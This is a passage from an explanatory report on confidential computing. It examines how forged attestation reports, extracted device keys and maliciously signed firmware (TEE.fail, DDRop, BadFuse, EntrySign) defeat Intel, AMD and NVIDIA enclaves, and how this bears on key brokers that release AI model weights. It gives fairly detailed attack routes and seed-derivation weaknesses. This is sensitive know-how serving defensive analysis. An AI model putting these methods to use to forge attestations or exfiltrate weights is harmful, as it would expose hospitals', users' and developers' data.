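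WireTap tested forged attestation reports on four blockchain networks. One was Secret Network, which runs programs on encrypted data inside enclaves on its members' servers. When the researchers joined its test network with a forged report, the network checked the report, accepted it as valid, and sent them the consensus seed, the secret from which it derives its encryption keys.

In October 2025 the group extended the work to TDX and to servers with DDR5 memory, under the name TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues worked on a fifth-generation Xeon, and Intel's announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), also lists the fourth generation and Xeon 6. This time the researchers obtained the device key itself, from a machine with UpToDate status. They again spent under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of comparable equipment at about $170,000.

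*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the time needed was about 15 minutes. The researchers forged a TDX report with nonsense measurements, and Intel's software still gave it UpToDate status, which shows how little that status depends on what the machine is running. A hospital with its own reference values would have rejected the report, but a thief who wanted the hospital's records would have copied those values into the forgery.

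Chuang and colleagues also tried the forgeries on working software, including a non-production copy of BuilderNet. BuilderNet is part of the Ethereum blockchain system and uses TDX to keep its server operators from seeing or exploiting users' transactions. The researchers found that a dishonest operator could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. They also broke the TDX protection of applications built with dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala Network, and bypassed NVIDIA's GPU attestation. They too ran a bot that signed false reports, until Intel added the bot's key to the revocation list.

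The AMD part of TEE.fail is weaker evidence that attackers can forge reports. On a Zen 5 server, TEE.fail extracted signing keys from a program running inside a protected virtual machine. The keys belonged to the program, and AMD had not certified them to identify a chip, so they could not sign an AMD attestation report. Extracting device-key seeds from AMD's older Milan processors is closer to the Intel experiments, because those seeds let an attacker sign as the chip.

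### False reports that a genuine chip signs

An attacker can also obtain a false report without stealing a key. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues showed in *DDRop* that they could make a real TDX server sign one. They started a virtual machine under their own control, which in an actual attack could contain any back door. They then replaced its recorded launch measurement with that of a trusted program. When the virtual machine requested a report, the TDX module included the false measurement, and the server signed the report with its own keys.

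DDRop does not need a stolen signing key and reports no extraction of one. A thief with a device key can sign reports without the genuine server, but an attacker who uses DDRop needs that server for every report, with a small circuit board attached to its memory and its operating system or hypervisor under the attacker's control. The parts for the board cost $159 when bought for a batch of ten.

DDRop also goes further than a stolen key. The researchers switched a victim's running virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form, and restored the original settings. Each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of setting the debug bit, and the victim's attestation status did not change. This worked only in TDX's default memory protection mode. TDX's stronger mode would prevent it, but De Meulemeester and colleagues say that even there an attacker could falsify the launch measurement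 of their own virtual machine. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers, DDRop is the first attack of its kind to tamper with an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading from it.

AMD's technology had a comparable failure in the same month. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's protected virtual machines that uses only software, so the attacker needs no circuit board or physical access to the machine. A malicious hypervisor interferes with the security processor as it starts, so that important memory protections never take effect. The hypervisor can then read and change a customer's memory or forge valid attestation reports.

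An investigator who finds a false report with a valid signature should therefore not assume that the key was stolen. If false reports under one certificate arrive from several places at once, or while the real server is switched off, the key was more likely stolen. If they come only from one server, its owner may have tampered with it without extracting the key. Revoking that server's certificate would stop both kinds of false report, but if tampering was the cause, the same method would still work on another server.

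### The attacks that chipmakers exclude

Intel and AMD did not dispute that TEE.fail works. Intel said the research did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has also indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption in current processors. They expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

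Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a customer who rents a server in a well-guarded data centre. Someone would have to bring equipment past guards and access controls, attach it to a working machine, and leave with the key, all without a colleague noticing. The exclusion is much less reasonable for a blockchain network that lets strangers join with their own servers, because an attacker can keep the server on his own premises and take as much time as he wants. Chuang and colleagues point out that many such applications adopted enclaves precisely to avoid trusting whoever runs the machine.

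The guards at the hospital's cloud company can't rule out forged reports, because they protect only the keys of the servers in that building and a forger can use a key from a server elsewhere. He can buy a server of an accepted type, extract its key in his own workshop, and use it to impersonate a machine in the guarded building. A dishonest administrator at the cloud company who can access the hypervisor but not the machine room could get such a key from someone else and run the hospital's program without enclave protection.

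A standard TDX report does not show where the chip is. Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that anyone could run it in a basement and produce a TDX report that looks exactly like one from Google's data centre. To rule out such a machine, the hospital needs separate proof of who hosts the server. Without that proof, it relies on the physical security of every server whose certificate it would accept, wherever that server is.

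### What the forger receives

A thief can use a stolen device key to sign data but not to decrypt it. If the hospital has already sent its records to a genuine enclave, a thief who gets a device key the next day cannot read them with that key, because other keys protect the connection and the enclave's memory.

A forged report also would not let an attacker decrypt data that an SGX enclave has stored on disk. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* explains that the hardware manages the keys for such data, and that the keys depend on the platform and on one of the enclave's two identities. A forger can write both identities into a report, but that does not change which keys a processor derives, so his own computer would not produce the right ones.

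An attacker can use forged reports to obtain secrets that nobody has sent yet. For example, PowerDVD, a program for playing films on disc, relied on SGX to protect the keys that decrypt Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, and it accepted machines that were not fully up to date. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* reports that researchers extracted attestation keys from an outdated machine and used them to obtain disc keys through the program's normal supply process.

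The forger also has to get the verifier to deal with his machine. A cloud company already controls the servers its customers connect to, and a blockchain network may let anyone apply. An outsider with a stolen key could not use a forged report against the hospital unless he could redirect its traffic to his machine. If he did receive the connection, he could also send back false results, which might hurt a hospital as much as the loss of its records.

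Existing secrets lose their protection if a genuine enclave will share them with a new machine. Secret Network's validators all hold the same master key. Briefly's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes how the WireTap researchers forged reports good enough to obtain such keys, and could then decrypt the stored data of programs across the network. It describes the same result for Phala. The researchers did not have to break into the other members' enclaves, because the network was designed to give the shared secret to any machine with an acceptable report. Customers should look for the same weakness wherever enclaves copy keys to one another, for instance to keep a service running when a server fails.

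Someone who steals a key may also have other ways to read memory. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key directly from the Secret Network enclave on a server they controlled, and used it to obtain the network's master key. They already had a device key with which they could have forged a report, but they didn't use it, so revoking it would not have stopped them.

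## Malicious firmware with a genuine signature

A thief with a firmware signing key can change what real chips do, so he doesn't need to imitate one. His firmware passes the chip's signature check and runs beneath the enclaves that firmware is supposed to protect. When the hospital asks for an attestation report, a genuine chip signs it with its own device key, under a certificate the chipmaker issued.

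The attacker also does not have to redirect the hospital's connection, as a forger would, because the malicious firmware runs on the server the hospital rented. Memory encryption does not protect the hospital's data either, because the firmware manages the encryption keys.

### What the firmware controls

On AMD's server chips, the most important firmware runs on the security processor, which handles the memory keys and signs reports. According to Asad and colleagues, the processor also carries out every command to launch, activate or move a virtual machine, and records each machine's measurement and settings. A thief who replaced its firmware could therefore start a virtual machine containing a back door and report the measurement of the clean version.

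Buhren and Krachenfels made a simpler change. They disturbed the power supply of a Zen 2 server chip so that it accepted firmware signed with their own key. They then altered the firmware that manages enclaves to ignore a customer's ban on debugging, which let the server's operator have a virtual machine's memory decrypted on request. The virtual machine's measurement covers its own contents and not the firmware underneath, so it stayed the same, and a customer who checked the report would have accepted it.

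An attacker could also target microcode, which runs inside the main processor cores and determines how they carry out some of a program's instructions. Hostile microcode could make the hospital's program go wrong even if the program were exactly the one the hospital had measured. For instance, the instruction that supplies random numbers for encryption keys could return predictable numbers.

### Version numbers, firmware hashes and DICE

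Altered firmware has a different hash from the original. A verifier can detect the change if it receives the hash, has the expected value to compare it with, and can trust the code that computed the hash. Chips differ in how far they meet these conditions.

AMD's reports and certificates contain no hash of the security processor's firmware. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), each device certificate gives the chip's identifier and a version number for each firmware component, including the bootloader, the enclave firmware and the microcode. Whoever signs the bootloader also chooses its version number, which is in the signed header. A thief would give a malicious bootloader the current version number, and the chip would derive the same device key as it does with AMD's own release.

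The IETF wiki page *AMD Key Distribution Service* describes the certificate as vouching for one processor and the authentic AMD firmware on it. That is true only while only AMD can sign firmware, because two firmware components with the same version number get the same certificate. Intel's device certificates also represent a machine's patch level, so altered microcode with a current version number would probably go undetected on Intel's servers too.

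Intel treats the TDX module more strictly. The processor, not the module, writes the module's hash into the TDX report. A verifier that compared this hash with those of the modules Intel had released would therefore catch a thief who could sign only TDX modules. If the thief could also sign microcode, or the Intel loader that measures the module, he could presumably make the processor report a genuine module's hash for a malicious one.

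Attestation reports from NVIDIA's GPUs contain measurements of the firmware and driver. After a key theft, whether these measurements reveal malicious firmware depends on which part the attacker has replaced. If unaltered code takes the measurements, the report will show an unfamiliar hash for the attacker's firmware. But the attacker's firmware can copy the expected values if it takes the measurements itself, so a matching hash would not show that the expected firmware is running.

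The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group, makes the chip's keys depend on the firmware itself. Each chip has a unique secret $U$. At every start, fixed code, typically in ROM, hashes the first piece of replaceable firmware, $F$, and combines the result with the secret:

$C = H(U, H(F))$

The fixed code then blocks access to $U$ until the next restart and passes only $C$ to the firmware, which uses it to make keys. If one byte of $F$ changes, $C$ changes, and so does every key made from it. The calculation doesn't use the firmware's signature. A thief's firmware may pass the signature check and start, but its keys will differ from those the chipmaker's firmware makes, and it can't work out the chipmaker's firmware's keys without $U$.

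This helps the hospital only if a certificate connects each key with a hash. The chipmaker can refuse to certify any key that does not come from firmware it released. Alternatively, the ROM code can use its own identity key to sign a certificate containing the hash of the firmware it is about to start. Caliptra follows DICE in using this second method. The signing key that NVIDIA's GPUs derive at start-up gives the same protection only if fixed code derives the key and certifies it together with the firmware's hash.

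Shen and Qin note that AMD's design, like DICE, is meant to confine the chip's root secret to ROM code, but AMD's chips combine the secret with the firmware's version number, while DICE uses the firmware's hash. They suggest a DICE-like scheme as one possible repair, but point out that it would stop newer firmware from signing as an older version, which AMD's design deliberately allows, and would prevent AMD from issuing two different releases under one version number.

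Shen and Qin also suggest mixing the public key that verified the firmware into the calculation. This would stop an attacker who had tricked a chip into accepting some other key, but not one who had stolen AMD's own signing key, because the thief's firmware would verify under the same public key as AMD's.

Both hashes and DICE require the verifier to know which hashes are good. For about twenty years, ordinary computers have had a chip that records hashes of their start-up software. But according to Unmitigated Risk, nobody built a large-scale system for distributing the correct hashes, and vendors still rarely publish them. The blog contrasts this with Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests from Apple devices. Apple publishes every production build in a public log, and users' devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match the log.

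If the verifier gets its list of approved firmware hashes from the chipmaker, a thief who had also stolen the key that signs these reference values could add his firmware's hash to the list as well as load the firmware. A customer who kept an independent copy of the list might notice the extra entry.

| What identifies the firmware | Where it applies | With the firmware signing key alone | With the reference-value key as well |
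|---|---|---|---|
| A version number | AMD's security processor firmware and microcode; Intel's microcode | The thief uses the current number and passes | He gains little, because he passes already |
| A hash in the report | Intel's TDX module; NVIDIA's GPU firmware and driver | He passes only if he controls the code that takes the measurement, or if nobody checks the hash | He can have his own hash accepted |
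| A key derived from the hash (DICE) | Caliptra | His firmware gets a different key, with its own hash in the certificate | He can have that hash accepted |

### How AMD's version numbers produce device keys

On AMD's chips, a thief with the firmware signing key can go on to forge reports on other computers. The best evidence concerns Milan, the third generation (Zen 3) of AMD's EPYC server processors and the first with SEV-SNP, the current form of AMD's enclaves.

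Each Milan chip has a root seed in its fuses. The chip hashes the seed repeatedly, and the firmware's version number, from 0 to 255, determines how many times. The seed for version $s$ is

$S_s = H^{255-s}(S_{255})$

where $S_{255}$ is the root seed, $H$ is the hash function SHA-384, and the exponent is the number of times the chip applies it. The chip then turns the resulting seed into a device key.

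Suppose version 3 has a security hole and AMD releases version 4 to fix it. The seed for version 4 is the root seed hashed 251 times, and hashing it once more gives the seed for version 3. An attacker who has broken into version 3 would have to reverse the hash function to get the seed for version 4, and nobody has a practical method for that. So he can sign reports only as version 3 or older, and the hospital can refuse those.

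The protection depends on AMD controlling the version numbers. If a thief signs firmware and marks it as version 255, the chip applies the hash $255 - 255 = 0$ times, leaving the root seed unchanged. He can then hash the seed himself, 251 times for version 4, 250 times for version 5, and so on for any version.

The ROM code passes the firmware two values rather than the root seed itself. The first is the next seed down, which for firmware marked 255 is $S_{254}$ and yields the keys for every version up to 254. The second is a hash of the current seed with some zeros in front of it, from which the chip derives the keys for version 255. The thief can therefore calculate the device key for every version without seeing $S_{255}$, and Shen and Qin treat this as equivalent to having the root seed.

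A real device key depends on the version numbers of the security processor's bootloader, its operating system, the enclave firmware and the microcode. The chip runs through the same kind of chain for each component in turn, starting from the previous component's result. Buhren and Krachenfels point out that someone with the secrets available to one set of firmware can therefore lower the number of an early component and then claim 255 for the components after it. They do not consider this a vulnerability, because the low number would show that the underlying firmware was out of date. But a hospital that set a minimum only for the enclave firmware and microcode would miss the low number.

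The order also matters if a thief has only one of AMD's firmware signing keys. On Zen 3, AMD uses a separate key to sign the enclave firmware, which comes late in the chain. Under the derivation Buhren and Krachenfels describe, a thief with only that key could calculate device keys for every version of the enclave firmware and microcode under the server's current bootloader, but not under a newer one. AMD might therefore be able to stop him by releasing a bootloader with a higher version number that rejects firmware signed with the stolen key. This would not work if he could sign the bootloader itself.

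The attacker can calculate the key for the current version and download the matching certificate from AMD's key server, which generates certificates on request for a given chip and set of version numbers. He therefore does not need a certificate for version 255. The server accepts bootloader versions only up to 127. It would make little difference if the chip also refused higher numbers, because firmware marked 127 would still yield every key that the server certifies.

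The attacker can also calculate keys for firmware versions that AMD hasn't released yet. AMD's specification is inconsistent about whether he could get certificates for them early. According to one passage, the server returns an error for any version number above the latest release, but according to another, customers can fetch certificates for future firmware in advance. At worst, he would have to wait for the release to get the certificates. Unlike a thief with a single Intel device key, he can update his forgeries as quickly as AMD updates its firmware.

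In 2021, Buhren and Krachenfels used the method to run firmware marked as version 255 on a Zen 3 chip and derive the chip's device keys for all possible versions. Once they had tuned their equipment, the chip took 46.5 minutes on average to accept the firmware. If a thief had the right signing key, the chip would accept his firmware at the first attempt.

### BadFuse

Shen and Qin's 2026 BadFuse attack comes closer to showing what a thief could do with AMD's firmware signing key, because it uses only software, with no equipment attached to the chip. On an EPYC 7413, a Milan processor, a missing write protection in the hardware let them make the chip trust their public key instead of AMD's. Their private key then worked in place of AMD's firmware signing key on that chip.

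The researchers signed their own firmware, marked it as version 255, and obtained the root seed, which let them forge valid attestation reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not released. A second method in the same study recovered the seed without newly signed firmware, so even securing the signing key perfectly would not have protected this chip.

In BadFuse, Shen and Qin had to alter the chip permanently before it would accept their signature, and they would have to do the same to every other chip they wanted to use. AMD's real key, if stolen, would work immediately on every chip that checks firmware with the matching public key.

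Shen and Qin also needed a way to run their own code on the security processor, so they developed another attack, MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that is impossible on firmware from a certain 2021 release onwards. When Shen and Qin reported BadFuse in April 2026, AMD replied that its internal expert believed no action was necessary, since BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which depends on the vulnerability AMD had already disclosed.

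This answer does little to reassure a customer who distrusts the cloud company, since the cloud company decides which firmware its servers load. Shen and Qin report that Milan can't stop anyone from reinstalling the old bootloader, and AMD can't change the ROM code that contains the flaw. They consider AMD's 2021 fix effective against MilanLaunchy on its own, because an attacker who went back to the old firmware got only the old version's seed. With BadFuse, the attacker can go on to get the root seed. On Milan, an up-to-date version number in an attestation report is therefore no longer good evidence that the server runs up-to-date firmware.

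Nobody has shown that BadFuse works on later generations. Shen and Qin found that the Zen 4 and Zen 5 designs add a firmware check that rules out MilanLaunchy. They did not test whether those chips lack the write protection that would stop BadFuse, so an attacker who gets into the security processor some other way might still be able to use it.

In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed another possible way to run code on the security processor. The problem could let someone with physical access do so on several generations, from Milan to Turin, the Zen 5 line. AMD considers this outside its threat model but has issued fixes. It does not say that anyone has extracted a root seed this way. On Milan, the fix did not change the bootloader's version number, so AMD tells customers to check a separate bit in the platform information. A new version number would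 have been stronger evidence that the fix was installed, because it also gives the chip a new device key.

### EntrySign

EntrySign is Google's name for the insecure hash in AMD's microcode check. It does for microcode roughly what BadFuse does for the security processor's firmware.

*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), a post to a security mailing list, reproduced Google's first advisory. Google reported the vulnerability to AMD in September 2024, and AMD supplied a fix to its customers that December. Google made the vulnerability public on 3 February 2025 but held back most of the details for another month to give users time to re-establish trust in their protected machines.

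A later post by Solar Designer quotes Google's explanation that AMD had used a hash function that is secure only while its key stays secret. Every processor needed a copy of the same key to carry out the check. The key was an example printed in a NIST publication, and AMD had used it from Zen 1 to at least Zen 4. Even if AMD had chosen the key well, anyone who extracted it from one processor could have used it against all the others.

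Google demonstrated the result with microcode that made the processor's random-number instruction return 4 every time. To keep the demonstration from being used in attacks, the researchers also had the microcode mark each number as invalid, so that properly written programs would discard it. An attacker would leave out that safeguard. Google tested the microcode on a Milan server processor and a Ryzen laptop processor.

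The first advisory listed Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected, and AMD added Zen 5 to its bulletin in April 2025. Nspace and spq (2025) said in their talk *EntrySign* that they could run any microcode on all AMD processors from Zen to Zen 5. The attacker needs administrator rights on the machine itself, outside any virtual machine. This requirement does little to protect an enclave's customer from the cloud company, which has those rights.

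EntrySign also affects people who don't use enclaves. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) warns that malicious microcode could make the processor execute ordinary instructions incorrectly. It could also compromise System Management Mode, a privileged state in which the processor runs code that the operating system can't see. An intruder would first need administrator rights, but could then use microcode to bypass the operating system's defences.

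AMD replaced the weak function with a secure hash. The security processor installs the new check before the main cores can load tampered microcode. AMD also raised the enclave firmware's version number to 24 on Milan and 23 on Genoa, the Zen 4 line, so a hospital can refuse reports with lower numbers.

Those new numbers are useful because the microcode enters the key derivation only as a number. As Buhren and Krachenfels describe it, the security processor does the hashing and gives no seeds to the microcode. An attacker with only EntrySign would therefore have had no direct way to calculate the device key for the patched version. But someone who already had a chip's root seed could sign as the patched version the day it came out.

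The repair takes a long time to reach every machine. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that a complete fix requires a BIOS update from the computer's manufacturer. A machine with an old BIOS can't load microcode in the new signature format, so updated Linux kernels give it the last compatible version, from October 2025. The machine won't get later microcode fixes from the operating system until its owner updates the BIOS.

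A stolen microcode signing key would give an attacker the same power as EntrySign, but the same repair would not work, because the signature check would already be sound and the thief's signatures would pass it. AMD would have to make the processors stop accepting the key, perhaps also through the security processor if the thief could not sign that processor's firmware too.

### Getting the firmware onto a machine

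The thief still has to install his firmware, and the difficulty depends on who he is. A cloud company can already install firmware on the servers it runs. Shen and Qin list the ordinary ways to update an AMD server, all available to whoever runs it. An administrator can rewrite the flash memory through the small management computer on the motherboard, or from a command line available before the operating system starts. He can also load new enclave firmware or microcode after the server has booted.

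Restarting the server to install the hostile firmware stops the running virtual machines and gives the firmware control of whatever starts next. The hospital would see an interruption followed by a normal attestation report. Loading new enclave firmware on a running server might avoid the interruption.

An outsider must first either break into the cloud company's management systems or get malicious firmware into the supply of updates. AMD sends its firmware to computer and motherboard manufacturers, which include it in their own BIOS updates. An intruder at a manufacturer could insert altered AMD firmware into one of these updates, and if it were signed with the stolen key, it would pass AMD's check as well as the manufacturer's. One update could deliver the altered firmware to many customers without the attacker having to attack any of them directly.

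Some manufacturers permanently lock AMD processors to BIOS software they have signed. Shen and Qin report that most motherboard makers leave this feature off. Even when it is on, it would do little to stop a thief who can sign bootloaders, because the bootloader enforces most of it and the thief can replace the bootloader.

On an AMD chip, the thief may not need access to the victim's server. He can buy a server, run his signed firmware on it once, take the chip's seeds, and forge reports on any computer from then on. Reinstalling AMD's official firmware would remove the hostile code but would not stop the forgeries, because the seed in the fuses stays the same.

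Like other forgeries made with a device key, these usually expose only data that customers send later. But some customers let their virtual machines move between servers under the control of a helper called a migration agent. Buhren and Krachenfels explain that an attacker with a forged report could have such a machine moved to a server with a malicious agent, which could then decrypt the machine's memory. The attacker could therefore use the seeds of someone else's chip to expose those customers' data even when it is already inside a genuine enclave.

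If a cloud company uses AMD's alternative signing key, the VLEK, a thief inside the company might be able to do more with one of its chips. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) shows that the company requests what AMD calls hash sticks for this key, which suggests another chain of seeds. Shen and Qin say that the chip's own device key protects the VLEK during delivery. Someone with the root seed of one enrolled chip could therefore probably unwrap the VLEK as it arrived, and then sign reports that don't identify any chip.

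## Model weights released to attested machines

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a readable copy and enough suitable hardware can run the model. Developers who place weights on machines they don't own can encrypt them first. A key broker then releases the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation reports pass its checks. A thief who deceives the broker once gets the whole model and can keep it.

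### Why weights leave the developer's machines

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI developer Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), sets out principles for running AI models in enclaves. It explains that a developer might want to run its model on a cloud company's servers, at a site close to its users to reduce delays, or on a customer's premises. The developer would rather not give any of these hosts a copy.

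Confidential AI, a company that sells protected computing, gives a commercial example in *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*. A developer has spent millions of dollars training a specialised model and wants to license it to a customer. If the customer received readable weights, it could copy them and stop paying.

Encryption protects the weights in storage and on the network, and Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes an encrypted model as inert until it reaches an attested machine. But the machine has to decrypt the weights to use them. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports overheads of up to 10,000 times compared with ordinary computing. For enclaves, the same paper reports a 4 to 8 per cent loss of throughput on NVIDIA's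 H100 GPUs. On the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of about 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software.

Plans to protect models whose theft would be dangerous also include enclaves. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, defines five levels of security, and the top two cover attackers up to the most capable states. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends enclaves at those two levels, when they are available, on the conditions that the enclave includes protection against physical attacks, the key that encrypts the weights originates inside the enclave and stays there, and the enclave's code has passed an audit. Intel's and AMD's current products struggle to meet the first condition, because neither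 company claims to protect against the physical attacks that researchers have used on them.

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposed giving each GPU its own cryptographic identity. Model weights would stay encrypted until they reached a GPU, and only GPUs belonging to authorised parties could decrypt them. OpenAI called the technology nascent and its success "far from given".

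There is little public evidence of what OpenAI has built since. OpenAI's *Hardware Platform Security Architect*, an undated job advertisement, seeks someone to align new hardware with the company's "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements". *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that by mid-2027 both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services that keep users' queries inside enclaves. It notes that the same enclaves could protect the weights.

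### How a key broker releases the key

Designs differ in detail, but a typical release for a server with a GPU goes as follows.

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that only the broker holds. It sends the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key to the host.
2. The host starts an enclave on the CPU. The program inside generates a fresh key pair, sends the GPU a nonce, and receives the GPU's attestation report.
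3. The enclave sends the broker its own attestation report, which contains the new public key, together with the GPU's report and the encrypted data key.
4. The broker checks both reports, or has an attestation service check them. If they pass, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key, and sends it back.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted connection.

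NVIDIA's attestation service can do the check in the fourth step. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the service compares the GPU's report and the CPU's measurements with reference values, and the developer can then send the decryption keys to the virtual machine. Intel's Trust Authority can also check both, which Intel calls more secure than checking the GPU alone. When a customer asks for a GPU-only check, Intel's service passes the GPU's report to NVIDIA's service and copies the answer into its own signed result. A customer who sees only Intel's signature on that result is therefore also relying on NVIDIA's signature.

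The enclave's program is usually not secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to keep secrets out of it, because someone could extract them by reverse-engineering it, and they want the other parties to be able to audit its source code. A forger can therefore compute the measurement that the broker expects.

The broker's rules also have to identify the right program. Confidential AI found that two programs on the same server produced the same report, because the measurement covered what the server loaded at startup but not what it loaded later. Any program on the server could have requested another's secrets. The company had to add a separate way to identify each program before its broker could release keys safely.

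The broker's location determines how much a stolen chipmaker key would add to what an attacker can already do. The most convenient place is the cloud company's key service, but the cloud company could then bypass the rules and decrypt the weights without forging anything. An intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could also decrypt them without forgery, by editing the rules. Running the broker on the developer's machine avoids both problems, but the developer then has to build it securely and make it check reports correctly.

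Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a broker that itself runs in an enclave, an arrangement that RAND's top two levels effectively require. The developer then depends on attestation twice, because it must check the broker's report before trusting the broker with the weights. An attacker with a stolen device key might impersonate the broker and get the secrets directly from the developer.

### A GPU report from another computer

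TEE.fail tested what happens when someone can forge only the CPU's report. Chuang and colleagues had an Intel device key but no NVIDIA key. They could still take a genuine attestation, validly signed by NVIDIA, for a GPU in another computer and present it as their own.

They used this against two applications built with Phala's dstack toolkit. One hosted Jupyter notebooks, documents with code that users can run, and the other was a front end for a language model. They ran both applications' workloads with no enclave protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation. They do not report stealing any model's weights this way, but a key broker that made the same checks would have released its key to them.

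The trick works because a GPU's report identifies the GPU and its firmware but not the CPU enclave using it. On an honest server, the program in the CPU enclave provides that link. It challenges the GPU attached to its own machine, sets up an encrypted connection with it, and stops if the GPU fails the check. The broker doesn't observe these steps. It relies on the CPU's report as evidence that the right program is running and has carried them out, but if that report is forged, the program may not be running anywhere.

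*TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), still a draft in July 2026, proposes a standard format for combined attestation results from Intel enclaves and NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Before anyone released a key, the verifier would confirm that the components are cryptographically bound together, so that an attacker could not substitute one of them. Nertney (2026), an NVIDIA architect, named binding separate components to prevent relay and substitution attacks as one of the challenges the company had encountered.

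Data usually passes between the CPU and GPU enclaves through bounce buffers, areas of unprotected memory that hold only encrypted data. Newer hardware can connect the enclaves more directly with TDISP, a standard that brings the GPU inside the CPU's enclave, and a companion standard that encrypts the link between the two chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the CPU and GPU must both support this, and any switch between them must be able to carry the encrypted traffic.

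*Confidential AI with GPU Acceleration* describes Intel's Xeon 6 processors and NVIDIA's technology as ready for Intel's version, TDX Connect, once the software supports it. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid tested a server with a Xeon 6 processor and eight B200 GPUs. This hardware was already on sale and could supply the link, but the server's software still used bounce buffers.

A working hardware link between the CPU and GPU would stop a dishonest host without stolen keys from swapping GPUs, but it would not necessarily stop a thief with a CPU device key. If the CPU's report is the only evidence of the connection, the thief can forge that too. To stop him, the GPU would also have to report which CPU enclave it was connected to, in a form the broker could check against something other than the CPU's signature.

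Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe another design, in which only the GPU can use the decryption key and the CPU passes along encrypted data that it can't read. This resembles OpenAI's 2024 proposal. A stolen Intel key would be useless against it, because the broker would encrypt the data key for a particular GPU. The developer would then depend on NVIDIA's keys alone. In NVIDIA's own description, the decryption keys go to the virtual machine on the CPU, so the CPU's report still matters in that design.

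### Three stolen keys

The table assumes that the broker is outside the cloud company's control, requires reports from both the CPU and the GPU, and sends the decryption key to the CPU enclave.

| Stolen key | What passes falsely | What still holds | What else the thief needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Intel device key | The CPU's report, including the measurement and the public key | The limits in that chip's certificate; the GPU's signature on a fresh report | The encrypted weights, a connection the broker accepts, and a report from any suitable GPU |
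| Intel's root key | The CPU's report and the certificates behind it | The GPU's signature on a fresh report | The same |
| NVIDIA's firmware signing key | The GPU's check on its firmware, and possibly the firmware measurements in its report | The CPU's report and the identity of the program in the enclave | A way to install firmware on the GPUs that run the model, and a way to copy the weights out |

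A device key is most useful to someone who already hosts the model. In Confidential AI's example, the customer stores the encrypted weights and has a connection that the broker expects it to use. If the customer also extracts the device key from its own server, it can forge a report that names its own public key. The broker then sends back the data key, and the customer decrypts the weights on an ordinary computer. In the broker's log, the request could look like a routine restart of a server that the developer had approved.

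An outsider with the same key must also steal the encrypted weights and get a request to the broker that satisfies any login or network restrictions. He can get the GPU's report more easily, by renting a GPU of an accepted type and having it answer the broker's challenge. He doesn't need to run the model on that GPU.

A thief who wants only one model's weights gains little from having Intel's root key instead of a single device key, because one successful forgery with the device key already gives him all the weights. The root key is more dangerous because he could also use it to deceive every other broker that accepts Intel's processors. A broker with a list of approved chips would still be safe if the list contained each chip's public key, but if it contained only identifiers, the thief could copy an approved one into a certificate of his own.

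If the root key were stolen, the developer would also have to decide whether to close the broker to all Intel machines. NVIDIA says that attestation typically happens once, when a workload starts. Models already running could therefore continue if the broker closed, but any server that restarted would not get its key back, so the number of working servers would fall over time. If the broker stayed open, the developer could no longer use certificates to tell real machines from invented ones.

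A thief who has NVIDIA's firmware signing key doesn't need to deceive the broker about the CPU. The server is real, the enclave is running the right program, and the broker is correct to trust it. The enclave decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU, where the thief's firmware can read them. The thief doesn't need to obtain the encrypted weights or deal with the broker, because the developer's service does both. He does need to get his firmware onto the GPUs, which is easy for the host and much harder for an outsider.

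A B200 GPU has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a terabyte of weights occupies at least six GPUs, and an attacker would need his firmware on each one to collect all the weights at once. The firmware could also read users' prompts and the model's answers as they passed through.

Outsiders can't easily judge how likely the GPU's report is to reveal the altered firmware. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) could draw on the source code of only one component, the software module that connects the operating system to the GPU. It resorts to speculation about the inner workings of some components that its experiments could not reach.

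NVIDIA says that the signing key built into each GPU is never exposed to firmware. If so, hostile firmware could not steal the GPU's permanent identity, though it can steal a processor's identity on AMD's Milan chips. The thief would have to keep his firmware on the GPUs for as long as he wanted to use them.

### Copying a terabyte

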